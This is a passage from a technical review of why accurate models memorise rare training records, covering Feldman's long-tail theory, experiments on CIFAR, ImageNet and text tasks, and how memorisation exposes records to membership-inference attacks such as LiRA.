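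| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 4,950 | 0.01/*n* | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 184,000 | 1/*n* | 18.4 points |

With 10,000 records, the more common subpopulations appear about ten times each and practically all the singletons are outliers, so memorising them barely improves accuracy. With a million records, the former outliers have become atypical records, and memorising each one improves accuracy by 1/*n*.

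Memorisation is therefore necessary only if some of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*, however many singletons there are. Feldman proved that τ₁ is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of the data that comes from subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. He also proved that τ₁ is negligible if the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/*n*. The two-frequency population has such a gap when *n* is 10,000. A Zipf distribution has no gaps, so some of its subpopulations have frequencies close to 1/*n* at any dataset size up to the number of subpopulations.

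Feldman's model has no clear boundary between atypical records and outliers. In the example with 50,000 subpopulations, even the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/*n*, so every singleton has some value.

Standard theory leads to the opposite conclusion. Its guarantees about performance on new data make no assumptions about how common the subpopulations are, so they must hold even if every singleton is an outlier. A learner that used these guarantees to decide how much to memorise would ignore all the singletons.

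### Mislabelled records

The argument so far assumes that every training label is correct. If some are wrong, a learner should predict the label for a singleton that is most likely to be correct given all the data it has seen. That is normally the label in the dataset, unless errors are very common or the other records are strong evidence for a different label. Feldman showed that not fitting a singleton then increases the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely one.

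Suppose there are ten classes and a fifth of the labels have been replaced with random ones, some of which will be right by chance. With no other clues, a singleton's label is correct with probability 0.82, and each of the other nine labels has a probability of 0.02. This margin of 0.8 reduces the expected error added by each unfitted singleton from 0.27/*n* to about 0.22/*n* in the two-frequency example with 1,000 records. A near-optimal learner will still memorise the singletons, including the 18% with wrong labels, because it cannot tell which those are. The same argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled record with many correctly labelled neighbours, because memorising its wrong label can lower accuracy.

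### From single inputs to subpopulations

In the simple model, the same input can appear again, but exact copies of a photograph rarely appear. Someone could alter an accurate image classifier to give wrong answers only on the exact images in its training data. It would then fit none of its training records but be just as accurate on new photographs. Fitting a record is therefore useful only if it also changes the predictions on similar records.

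Feldman calls this link subpopulation coupling. For a singleton, its strength is a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. Over repeated training runs, the model's predictions for the singleton follow one distribution, and its predictions for a random member of the same subpopulation follow another. A coupling strength of λ₁ means that the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of labels differ by at most 1 − λ₁. Each unfitted singleton then adds λ₁τ₁ to the error. At a strength of 1, the model treats the whole subpopulation as it treats the singleton and the added error is unchanged, while at 0.5 it is half as large.

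Coupling is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training record. If every subpopulation is a tight cluster far from the others, one memorised record determines the label for its entire cluster, and λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proved strong coupling for a family of linear classifiers if the data have very many dimensions and different subpopulations lie in nearly perpendicular directions. In his example, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as the square of the number of records.

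Feldman has no such proof for deep neural networks. He expects coupling there because their final layers behave somewhat like both of these methods. That is a reasonable guess, but experiments are needed to test whether memorising records helps real networks with similar ones. Section 4 discusses this question.

Memorisation may help more than coupling suggests. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied records that combine several features, some of which occur only once in the training data. They proved that a linear model that fits its training data as closely as possible can handle combinations of these rare features that appear in no training record.

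They found something similar in small neural networks that had to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Some characters appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately could correctly total a new input containing two such characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. Networks with regularisation strong enough to prevent memorisation did much worse, as did those that processed the three images as one. In such tasks, a rare record contributes more to accuracy than the frequency of its subpopulation would suggest. The result concerns particular kinds of model, so it does not show that every accurate learner has to memorise.

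### Where the premises can fail

Pre-training weakens the premise that a model cannot accurately predict labels for subpopulations it has not seen. Many developers now start from a model already trained on a huge general dataset. Such a model may well recognise a photograph of an unusual heron as a bird without having seen a labelled example.

If a learner would label 90% of singletons correctly without training on them, memorising can only improve the remaining 10%. In the two-frequency example with 1,000 records, memorising no singletons raises error by about 1.8 points for this learner, compared with 16.6 points for one that guesses among ten labels. The average memorisation score needed to fit the singletons falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

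But pre-training helps only when the label follows from general knowledge. It cannot reveal which patient relapsed or what somebody's phone number is. The large pre-training dataset also has a long tail, so some of the memorisation may have happened earlier, on other people's records.

Unlabelled data could weaken the premise that a single example does not show how common its subpopulation is. Suppose the learner in the two-frequency example has a million unlabelled records as well as its 1,000 labelled ones. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/1,000 would appear about 1,000 times among the unlabelled records, while one with a frequency of 1/1,000,000 would appear about once. If the learner can recognise members of the same subpopulation without their labels, it can identify the outliers and skip them. It would still have to memorise the labels of the 184 atypical records, because it has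 only one label for each of their subpopulations. The benefit is less clear under a Zipf distribution, where frequencies decline gradually and no sharp gap separates atypical subpopulations from outliers.

The theory also assumes that nothing about a record's appearance hints at how common its subpopulation is, but real outliers are often recognisable, for example as corrupted files. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise existing work, including the theory, for grouping valid rare records with noise and errors. They describe tests that could separate the two, such as checking whether several separately trained models agree about a record. Such tests might well catch mislabelled records, but a correctly labelled photograph from a one-in-a-million subpopulation could pass them as easily as one from a one-in-a-thousand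 subpopulation. The tests therefore do not remove the uncertainty about frequency.

There is an unstated premise as well, that memorising a useless record does no damage elsewhere. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, examined when this is true in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class and has at least as many adjustable weights as training records. Each training value is a true signal plus random noise with variance σ². If a model's average squared error on the training data is far below σ², it has fitted the noise as well as the signal. When the signal is also random, with a bell-shaped distribution of variance *v* and no further structure, the best possible predictor has

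training error = σ² × σ² / (*v* + σ²)

With *v* = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the training error is about 1% of the noise level, so the best predictor fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. With σ² = 100, the training error is 99% of the noise level, and a learner that fits the data more closely than that will do worse on new data.

If the learner knows in advance that most of the weights are close to zero, memorisation is necessary only when there is very little noise. Cheng and Barber give no simple rule for intermediate noise levels. Their setting has no subpopulations or singletons, but their finding agrees with Feldman's result for noisy labels that memorising helps when a training label is more trustworthy than any other information the learner has.

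### From labels to whole records

The theorem concerns labels. A label chosen from ten options takes little more than three bits to store, whereas an X-ray takes millions, and a hospital would be far more worried about a model that stored the X-ray. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues (2020) found problems in which accurate learners have to store nearly everything about many of their training records, including details irrelevant to the task.

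In one of these problems, each record is a string of *d* bits. Every subpopulation has its own small set of positions where all its members have the same bits, and the remaining bits are random. The learner sees labelled examples and must say which subpopulation a new string belongs to.

Suppose there are 1,000 subpopulations, each with 500 fixed bits out of 10,000, and the learner has one example of each. The learner cannot tell which 500 bits of an example are fixed, but it can store the whole string and compare new strings with it. A new member of the same subpopulation will match the stored string at about 5,250 positions, since it shares the 500 fixed bits and about half of the others by chance. A string from another subpopulation will match at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. This difference of five standard deviations is enough to pick the right subpopulation out of 1,000.

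If the learner saves space by storing only 1,000 of the bits, about 50 of them will be fixed ones. The expected number of matches is then 525 for the correct subpopulation and 500 for any other, with a standard deviation of about 16. The lead shrinks to 1.6 standard deviations, and many of the 999 other subpopulations will match better by luck. The learner therefore needs to store most of the string, even though 95% of it is irrelevant.

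Brown and colleagues proved that this holds for every learner. They measured how much a model reveals about its training records to somebody who already knows everything about the population, so general knowledge does not count as memorisation. If a learner is close to the best possible accuracy, its model reveals at least a constant fraction of all *nd* bits in the dataset.

In another problem, modelled on predicting the next word of a text, they proved that near-optimal models must encode a large group of training records almost completely. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string, and the records are noisy copies of its opening part. The learner must later predict the next bit at a position that is not given during training, so it has to keep the whole copy, including its errors.

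These results concern how much information a model contains, but an attacker may not be able to extract it. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data of the first kind. They recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons on average by searching for inputs to which a classifier gave a high probability for a particular label.

The proofs assume that the subpopulations are unrelated, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a big simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as each record mixes useful with irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which. The results also depend on having little data per subpopulation. With as many equally common subpopulations as records, about 37% of the records are singletons. Once records far outnumber subpopulations, singletons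 disappear and a much smaller model can be just as accurate.

### More examples, less to memorise

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how the amount of memorisation required falls as examples accumulate. In their basic problem, a learner sees *n* examples from a cluster and must then tell whether a new record belongs to that cluster or to the general background. Here *n* counts only the examples from that cluster, not the whole dataset. Each record is a list of *d* numbers, and the cluster's members are scattered around a common centre in a bell-shaped distribution.

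Two members of a cluster are only weakly correlated in each of their *d* numbers, at about 1/√*d*, but the *d* numbers together are enough to recognise a new member from a single example. At most about 1/*d* of the information a model retains about that example can be about the new record. The model needs roughly one bit about the new record to classify it, so it must retain roughly *d* bits about the example. With *n* examples, the learner can average them to estimate the cluster's centre more accurately. The relevant share then rises to about *n*/*d*, and the minimum the model must retain falls to about *d*/*n* bits.

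That total covers all *n* examples, so the average per example falls faster, as *d*/*n*². Five examples together require a fifth as much memorisation as one, so each requires a twenty-fifth as much on average. The total falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' problem with fixed bits, where each further example cuts it by a factor of four. Two random bits agree only half the time, so a few examples reveal which positions are fixed. In both problems, simple learners come close to the minimum, so the bounds are nearly exact.

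When the data consist of many clusters, each adds to the total according to how many examples it has. Singletons add the most, but clusters with two or three examples also contribute, so the effect declines gradually with cluster size. Feldman and colleagues suggest that large language models face the same task, because they predict the next token by treating similar contexts alike, and many kinds of context are rare. This is an analogy, since their theorems cover only clusters with simple mathematical forms.

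### Memorisation without a long tail

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion without assuming rare subpopulations. They studied problems where the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

Their measure of memorisation resembles the membership game in section 1. For each of *n* pairs of records, a coin toss decides which of the two goes into the training data. The measure is the number of bits the trained model reveals about the *n* tosses. Storing one record in full adds at most one bit, so a high total means the model reveals the membership of many records.

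A good learner for these problems needs about 1/ε² records to get within ε of the lowest possible loss. Attias and colleagues constructed a problem in which every learner that accurate produces, on some population, a model that reveals about 1/ε² bits of information about its training records. They also designed an attack that confidently identifies about 1/ε² members and rarely mistakes non-members for members. If the learner uses no more data than it needs, the attack exposes a constant fraction of its training records.

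This worst-case result shows that a hard population exists for each learner, not that ordinary data are like that. The problem also involves enormous models. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) note in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that the number of weights grows at least as fast as *n*⁴ log *n*, which means trillions of weights for 1,000 records.

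Sefidgaran and colleagues also dispute the conclusion. They take any learner that memorises, compress its model by projecting the weights at random onto far fewer dimensions, and round the result. They prove that the compressed model does not memorise its training data and has a comparable generalisation error. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. However, they define generalisation error as the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data. A small gap does not make a model accurate, since a model that ignored its training data would have no gap. Attias and colleagues' result, like Feldman's, is about learners that do nearly as well as possible on new data.

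## Evidence for and against the long-tail theory

Feldman's theory is hard to test directly because nobody can look up how common a subpopulation really is in a collection of photographs, but it does make predictions that researchers can check. Accurate models should memorise many training records, and removing those records should make the models worse on new data. Each useful memorised record should also help with only a few similar test examples, and most of those examples should depend on no other single record.

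Feldman and Zhang tested all three predictions with their subsampling estimator. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an easier dataset for comparison.

### Removing memorised images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and 36% of CIFAR-100's had a score of at least 0.25. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

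Training without that 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing any third of the data does some harm, so Feldman and Zhang also removed random sets of the same size. The drop was then smaller, at 2.6 points, probably because most of the random images were easy ones the model didn't need.

The difference of 0.8 points is small, though the comparison probably understates the value of rare images. A random third of the dataset includes about a third of the memorised images, and the memorised set includes mislabelled images that are better left out. However, an image with a high score might be hard to classify rather than rare, and hard images can be useful for other reasons.

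*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) also compared removing memorised images with removing random ones, but in networks that learn from unlabelled images. Its results supported Feldman and Zhang's view that memorisation helps networks generalise.

### Matching training images to test images

Feldman and Zhang tested the third, more specific prediction by looking for pairs of images from the same class, one from the training data and one from the test data. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to make a correct answer on the test image at least 15 percentage points more likely (an influence of at least 0.15).

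| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such partner | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, almost nine in ten of the affected test images were paired with only one training image, as the theory predicts if most useful memorised records are singletons. MNIST had few pairs, which also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

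They then retrained CIFAR-100 models without the training images in the pairs, which make up at most 2% of the dataset. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. The affected images accounted for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost, so removing the training images barely changed accuracy on the rest of the test set.

This is the best evidence for the theory. Feldman could not prove that memorising one record helps a deep network label similar ones, and here it clearly did. But the affected test images were less isolated than the subpopulations in his model. Models trained without the paired training records still labelled 45% of these images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes, so they had learned a good deal about the images from the rest of the training data.

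Most memorised images had no such partner. On CIFAR-100, at most 6% of the 18,099 images with scores of at least 0.25 appeared in a pair. This is roughly what the theory predicts. In section 3's Zipf example, a singleton's subpopulation has an expected frequency of 0.47/50,000, so 10,000 test images would contain 0.09 members of it on average. The same calculation for ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, gives 0.02 per singleton, but the actual number of pairs per memorised image was at most 0.004. Many ImageNet pairs may have had an influence just below 0.15, or more of its memorised images may have been outliers or ambiguous.

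It is less clear where in the network memorisation happens. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, they found almost no memorised images and concluded that most memorisation happens in earlier layers. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found something similar in a translation model, where scores based on the last three layers were much worse at detecting corrupted training examples. In language classification, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found that later layers were more involved in memorisation on tasks where models generalised better. Feldman had hoped to extend the theory to deep networks based on how their final layers behave. If earlier layers have already placed an odd photograph among ordinary members of its class, a proof about the final layer would miss most of the memorisation.

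### Near-duplicates

Feldman and Zhang report that the pairs with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot. They regard these as artefacts of how the collections were put together.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, compared each CIFAR-100 test image with its closest match in the training data and found that 891 of the 10,000 test images had duplicates there. They counted exact copies, edited versions of the same photograph, and different photographs that looked almost alike. One network misclassified only 2.9% of the test images with duplicates, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. When they replaced the duplicates in the test set with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 2.7 percentage points.

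Duplicates may not explain the whole of Feldman and Zhang's result, even though the 891 duplicates and the rise of 2.7 points are close to their 888 affected images and loss of 2.5 points. The duplicated images need not be the affected ones. A duplicate of an easy test image has little influence, because the model would have labelled that image correctly anyway.

More than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4. The images in these pairs looked very similar, but mostly did not come from the same set of photographs. If the share is also 80% for CIFAR-100 alone, about 812 of its pairs are in this range. Each makes a correct answer at least 15 percentage points more likely, so together they would add at least 1.2 points of accuracy (122 correct answers in 10,000). By this estimate, about half the benefit would remain without the near-duplicates. The estimate is rough,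 because it adds up effects measured one at a time and CIFAR-100 has unusually many near-duplicates.

*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) later estimated influence without retraining and, in the examples it shows, recovered the same CIFAR-100 pairs as the original measurements. This is good evidence that those measurements were sound. However, the paper describes these high-influence pairs as near-duplicates, so the result does little to support the weaker pairs that matter most for the theory.

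Duplicates also matter less in some datasets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 800 near-duplicates among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but calculated that a model with 93% accuracy would score only 0.6 points lower without them. For text, Zhang and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates from their dataset of web pages left the highest memorisation scores mostly unchanged. That test concerned copies within the training data, so it shows that duplicates did not create the high scores, but it does not show whether memorising those pages was useful.

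Near-duplicates don't strictly contradict the theory, because a subpopulation can be as narrow as one photo shoot, and memorising one picture from it helps if the model is later given others. CIFAR-100's test set contains such pictures because the training and test images came from the same web searches. A model in everyday use would rarely be given another picture from the same shoot, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how much memorisation helps in practice.

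### Language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text classification tasks. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions and answers by topic.

The film reviews came with labels for individual phrases, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical each sentence was. On average, positive phrases made up 23% of a negative sentence. The average was 36% for the tenth of negative sentences with the highest memorisation scores and 15% for the tenth with the lowest. Highly memorised reviews often praised something before dismissing the film, or the reverse. In the second task, one highly memorised example depended on the fact that an iPod is an MP3 player, and the two terms appeared together only once in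 the training data.

Removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on all three tasks. For film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. With 1,821 test sentences, the difference is about 13 sentences, averaged over five training runs.

These results agree with the theory but are not a strong test of it. A review that mixes praise and criticism is harder to classify than a plain one, but it isn't necessarily rare. Zheng and Jiang also used influence functions instead of retraining, and did not look for individual test sentences that depended on a single training sentence. They adjusted only the last few layers of a model already pre-trained on general text. That may be one reason the benefit was small, since a pre-trained model needs to memorise less.

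### When most of the tail is noise

Memorising rare examples can do more harm than good if most of them are errors. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* tested this on 100 million pairs of German and English sentences from the web, many of which were not translations of each other. A model trained on all the pairs scored 17.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely its output matches human translations. A model trained only on the 10% of pairs with the lowest memorisation scores reached 30.8.

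Training on the lowest 1% gave a score of just 19.6, possibly because those sentences were too simple for the model to learn much from. So some of the harder examples were useful, but most of the high-scoring ones were junk.

This result is compatible with Feldman's theorem, in which the benefit of memorising a singleton shrinks as its label becomes less trustworthy. The researchers also had extra information, because they calculated the scores with a model trained on a separate, cleaner collection of translations. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that memorisation helps when noise is low and can hurt when it is high. They add that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble ordinary datasets.

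### Keeping the data but memorising less

A more basic limitation of removal tests is that the model can learn nothing from a removed record, whereas Feldman's theorem is about a learner that has the record and does not fit its label. The tests show that memorised records are useful, but not that memorising them is the only way to benefit from them. To test that, researchers have to keep the records in the training data and change how the model is trained.

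Zhou and colleagues did this in the character-adding experiment from section 3, in which ten characters each appeared in only one training example. The simplest design that processed each image separately had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorised its training data. With a strong penalty on large weights to prevent memorisation, its test loss was 2.87, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02.

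The penalty may have damaged the network in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The test inputs also contained the same images of the rare characters as the training data, in new combinations. The experiment therefore shows that networks can reuse what they have memorised, but not that memorising one image of a character helps with other images of it. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorisation can hurt if a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to appear with something irrelevant.

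Distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher" instead of learning directly from the labels, is harder for the theory to explain. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, using 400 training runs for each. On CIFAR-100, distilled students memorised less than ordinary networks of the same size and were more accurate on new images.

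Distillation reduced memorisation very selectively. The researchers had sorted the training images by how their scores changed as networks got larger. About 17.5% had scores that kept rising, and these were often mislabelled or showed more than one kind of object. They made up 97% of the images that distillation made a student memorise less.

This suggests that training can skip some useless memorisation and keep the useful part. Under Feldman's theory, a learner cannot do this when the records worth memorising look the same as the others, but many of these images could probably be told apart. If a picture labelled "sunflower" clearly shows a bee, the other bees and sunflowers in the dataset are evidence against its label, so under the theory a learner need not memorise it. The teacher had also trained on the same images with their original labels, and large networks of this kind fit nearly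 all of them. With distillation, the final model can memorise less, but the process still depended on a model that memorised.

Lukasik and colleagues also found that the choice of network affects which images are memorised. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose with the number of layers up to 20 and then fell slightly, because larger networks could label more images correctly without having trained on them. As layers were added, more images also had scores near 0 or near 1. A high score under one network therefore does not prove that an image belongs to a long tail in the data, since a better network may label it correctly without memorising it.

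### More accuracy with more memorisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is another training method that improves accuracy, but it increases memorisation. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the model's current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss that any small change to those weights could cause:

minimise over *w* the maximum of *L*(*w* + *ε*), for all changes *ε* no larger than *ρ*

where *w* is the weights, *L* is the training loss and *ρ* is a small fixed distance. The resulting model is less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data.

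In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) calculated memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 images under SAM training and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for ordinary training. Fewer images had scores near 0 under SAM, and more were spread across the rest of the range. The increase was not concentrated at the top, where mislabelled images tend to be. The tiger images that SAM memorised more included close-ups of heads and pictures of tigers in water.

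They also divided the test images into five groups by how much each depended on a few training images rather than evenly on many. Nearly all of SAM's improvement was on images that depended on a few. On the most typical images, ordinary training was very slightly better. The theory predicts this pattern if the extra accuracy comes from memorising rare examples.

Two things weaken the comparison. The scores for ordinary training came from Feldman and Zhang's own models, so other differences in training may have contributed to SAM's improvement. The atypical test images that Kim and colleagues show had near-duplicates in the training data, so some of the improvement may also come from duplicates.

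SAM also made membership attacks more successful. For each dataset, the researchers trained 256 models on random halves of the data, attacked one of them and used the others as reference models. These are the results for the likelihood-ratio attack:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, SAM | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ordinary training | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, SAM |
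|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 76.5% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 46.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

A second attack that uses reference models gave the same pattern, except on the hospital records, where it identified 2.9% of members with ordinary training and 2.8% with SAM.

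Kim and colleagues identify an explanation for SAM's extra leakage besides the obvious one, more memorisation. SAM made models' confidence vary less on images they had not trained on, so fewer of those images received the extreme confidence that an attacker can mistake for a sign of membership. The researchers proved that this effect can occur in a simplified linear model that fits its training data exactly. The model's outputs on members are the same under ordinary training and SAM, but SAM brings its outputs on non-members closer to the point of indecision. At any given threshold, the attacker catches just as many members but wrongly flags fewer non-members, so all the extra leakage in this model comes from its outputs on non-members.

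## How memorisation becomes exposure to attack

As section 1 showed, an attack based on loss alone is unreliable even on the records it rates most likely to be members, because models also give a low loss to many easy records they were not trained on. Carlini and colleagues found that this attack did no better than guessing on their CIFAR-10 model at any false-positive rate below 20%.

To see why no single threshold works, take the two bee photographs from section 2, and suppose that models typically give the correct label these probabilities:

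| | Models trained with the photograph | Models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bee | 99% (loss 0.01) | 98% (loss 0.02) |
| Odd bee | 89% (loss 0.12) | 30% (loss 1.2) |

To identify the odd bee as a member, the attacker has to set the threshold above 0.12. The attack then labels the ordinary bee and thousands of other easy pictures as members, whether or not they are. A threshold below 0.02 correctly labels the ordinary bee a non-member when it is one, but misses the odd bee when it is a member. So the attack cannot single out the odd bee, even though training on it changed the model's output far more than training on the ordinary bee did.

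An attacker has to allow for the difficulty of each individual record. Some classes are harder than others, but Carlini and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each class did not help at low false-positive rates.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, does this by comparing the target model's output on a record with other models' outputs on the same record. Carlini and colleagues' main version has four steps:

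1. Train many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. Take the probability *p* that each model gives to the correct label, and convert it to a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Calculate the target model's score, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

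The result is the likelihood ratio. A high ratio means the target model's output is much more typical of models trained on the record than of models that weren't. Step 2 converts the probability to a score because neither probabilities nor losses follow a bell curve, but the converted scores roughly do. A probability of 50% becomes a score of 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

Here is the calculation for the two bees, with invented figures that match the probabilities above:

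| | Ordinary bee | Odd bee |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of models trained with it | 4.6 | 2.05 |
| Average score of models trained without it | 3.9 | −0.84 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 2 | 1 |
| Target model's probability for the correct label | 99% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 100 |

The target model has a lower loss on the ordinary bee than on the odd one, but models that never trained on the ordinary bee's photograph produce such outputs almost as often as models that did. For the odd bee, an output of 90% is about 100 times more likely from a model that trained on its photograph than from one that didn't.

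If the two curves are accurate, no other attack based on the same score can identify more members at the same false-positive rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Real pictures differ in the same way as the two bees. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses on four pictures, comparing models trained on each picture with models that weren't. The pictures differed in how high the loss was without that training and in how far the training could lower it. The two sets of losses were clearly separate for some pictures and largely overlapped for others.

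Carlini and colleagues also measured how much each part of the attack contributes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, giving each picture its own loss threshold raised the share of members caught from 0% to 1.7%. Converting the losses to scores raised it to 1.9%, and fitting bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target model with mirrored and shifted copies of each picture raised it to 8.4%. Overall accuracy rose much less, from 59.4% for the loss attack to 63.8% for the full attack.

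One set of reference models is enough to attack every record, because each record is in about half of the training subsets. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimator has the same design. *Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023) notes that LiRA's published code also draws its subsets from a single dataset, as the estimator does, and describes the attack as an estimate of memorisation with a statistical test added.

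### Why memorisation sets a minimum for exposure

*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) credits Yeom and colleagues with the argument, in 2018, that an attack's accuracy on a record depends on how much the model memorises it. Choi and colleagues turned this into a formal bound using a very crude attack, which ignores the probabilities and says "member" whenever the model's label for the record is correct. In section 2's notation, where *h* is a model trained with record *i* and *h′* is a model trained without it, the attack's error rates are

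true-positive rate = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

false-positive rate = Pr[*h′*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

A simple attack guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model predicts its label correctly. The attack's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction when the record was in the training set minus the probability when it was not, which is the definition of label memorisation. A record's exposure is the advantage of the best available attack, and this simple attack is always available, so the record's exposure is at least its label-memorisation score.

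The proof assumes an attacker who knows all the other training records. If the attacker knows only the population they came from, the same argument applies to the memorisation score averaged over random training datasets, which the subsampling estimator measures.

For the odd bee, the crude attack has a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so its advantage is 0.78. It is still a poor basis for an accusation, because if a tenth of the candidates are members, only 35% of the records it flags are members. LiRA can use a much stricter threshold because it takes the model's confidence into account. With the curves in the table, it would catch about 42% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 98% of the records it flagged would be members.

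A record can be more exposed to attack than its label memorisation indicates, because training on it can change a model's confidence without changing the label the model gives. Suppose a picture's average score is 7 among models trained with it and 4 among models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. These averages correspond to probabilities of 99.9% and 98.2% for the correct label. Practically every model in both groups labels the picture correctly, so the picture's label memorisation is almost 0. But the two groups' scores barely overlap, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can reach an advantage of 0.87.

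In general, the highest possible advantage is half the total area between the two curves, called the total variation distance. Label memorisation is the same distance for an attacker who sees only whether the model predicts the label correctly. Depending on the record, this attacker gets anywhere from almost none to all of the useful information.

Choi and colleagues' experiments found a strong link between memorisation and exposure to attack. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 15% of all members but 95% of those with memorisation scores above 0.8. Part of this link comes from the method, since LiRA and the memorisation score compare the same two groups of models. But Shokri and colleagues' older attack, which does not fit separate curves for each record, improved even more proportionally, from 0.4% to 54%.

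Attacks on memorised records also need fewer reference models. Choi and colleagues needed fewer than 20 for near-perfect attacks on highly memorised records, and often more than 200 to do as well on random ones. They argue that the number needed is inversely proportional to the memorisation score. Their proof supports this only loosely, because the theorem counts the target models an attacker would have to observe, not the reference models the attacker would have to train.

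### How detection grows with the shift

LiRA's success on a record depends on how far apart the two curves are relative to their width. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are *d* apart. A non-member's score is more than 3.09 above its average only 0.1% of the time, so the attacker sets the threshold there. The share of members above it is

true-positive rate = Φ(*d* − 3.09)

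where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its average.

| Separation (*d*) | Best possible advantage | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.26% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 82% |

Increasing the separation from 0.3 to 3 raises the advantage about sevenfold and the share of members caught about 176-fold. The threshold is so far above the non-members' average that a shift of 0.3 takes hardly any members past it, while a shift of 3 takes nearly half. A moderate difference in memorisation can therefore make a very large difference to how often an attacker can confidently identify a record. The bees' separations, 0.35 and 2.9, are close to these two cases.

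The width of the curves matters as much as the distance between them. If a record's averages are 3 apart but the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, they are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the attacker catches 5.6% of members instead of 46%. Two records can therefore have the same score on a measure that captures only the average change, such as counterfactual memorisation, even when one is much more exposed.

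### Attacks that need fewer reference models

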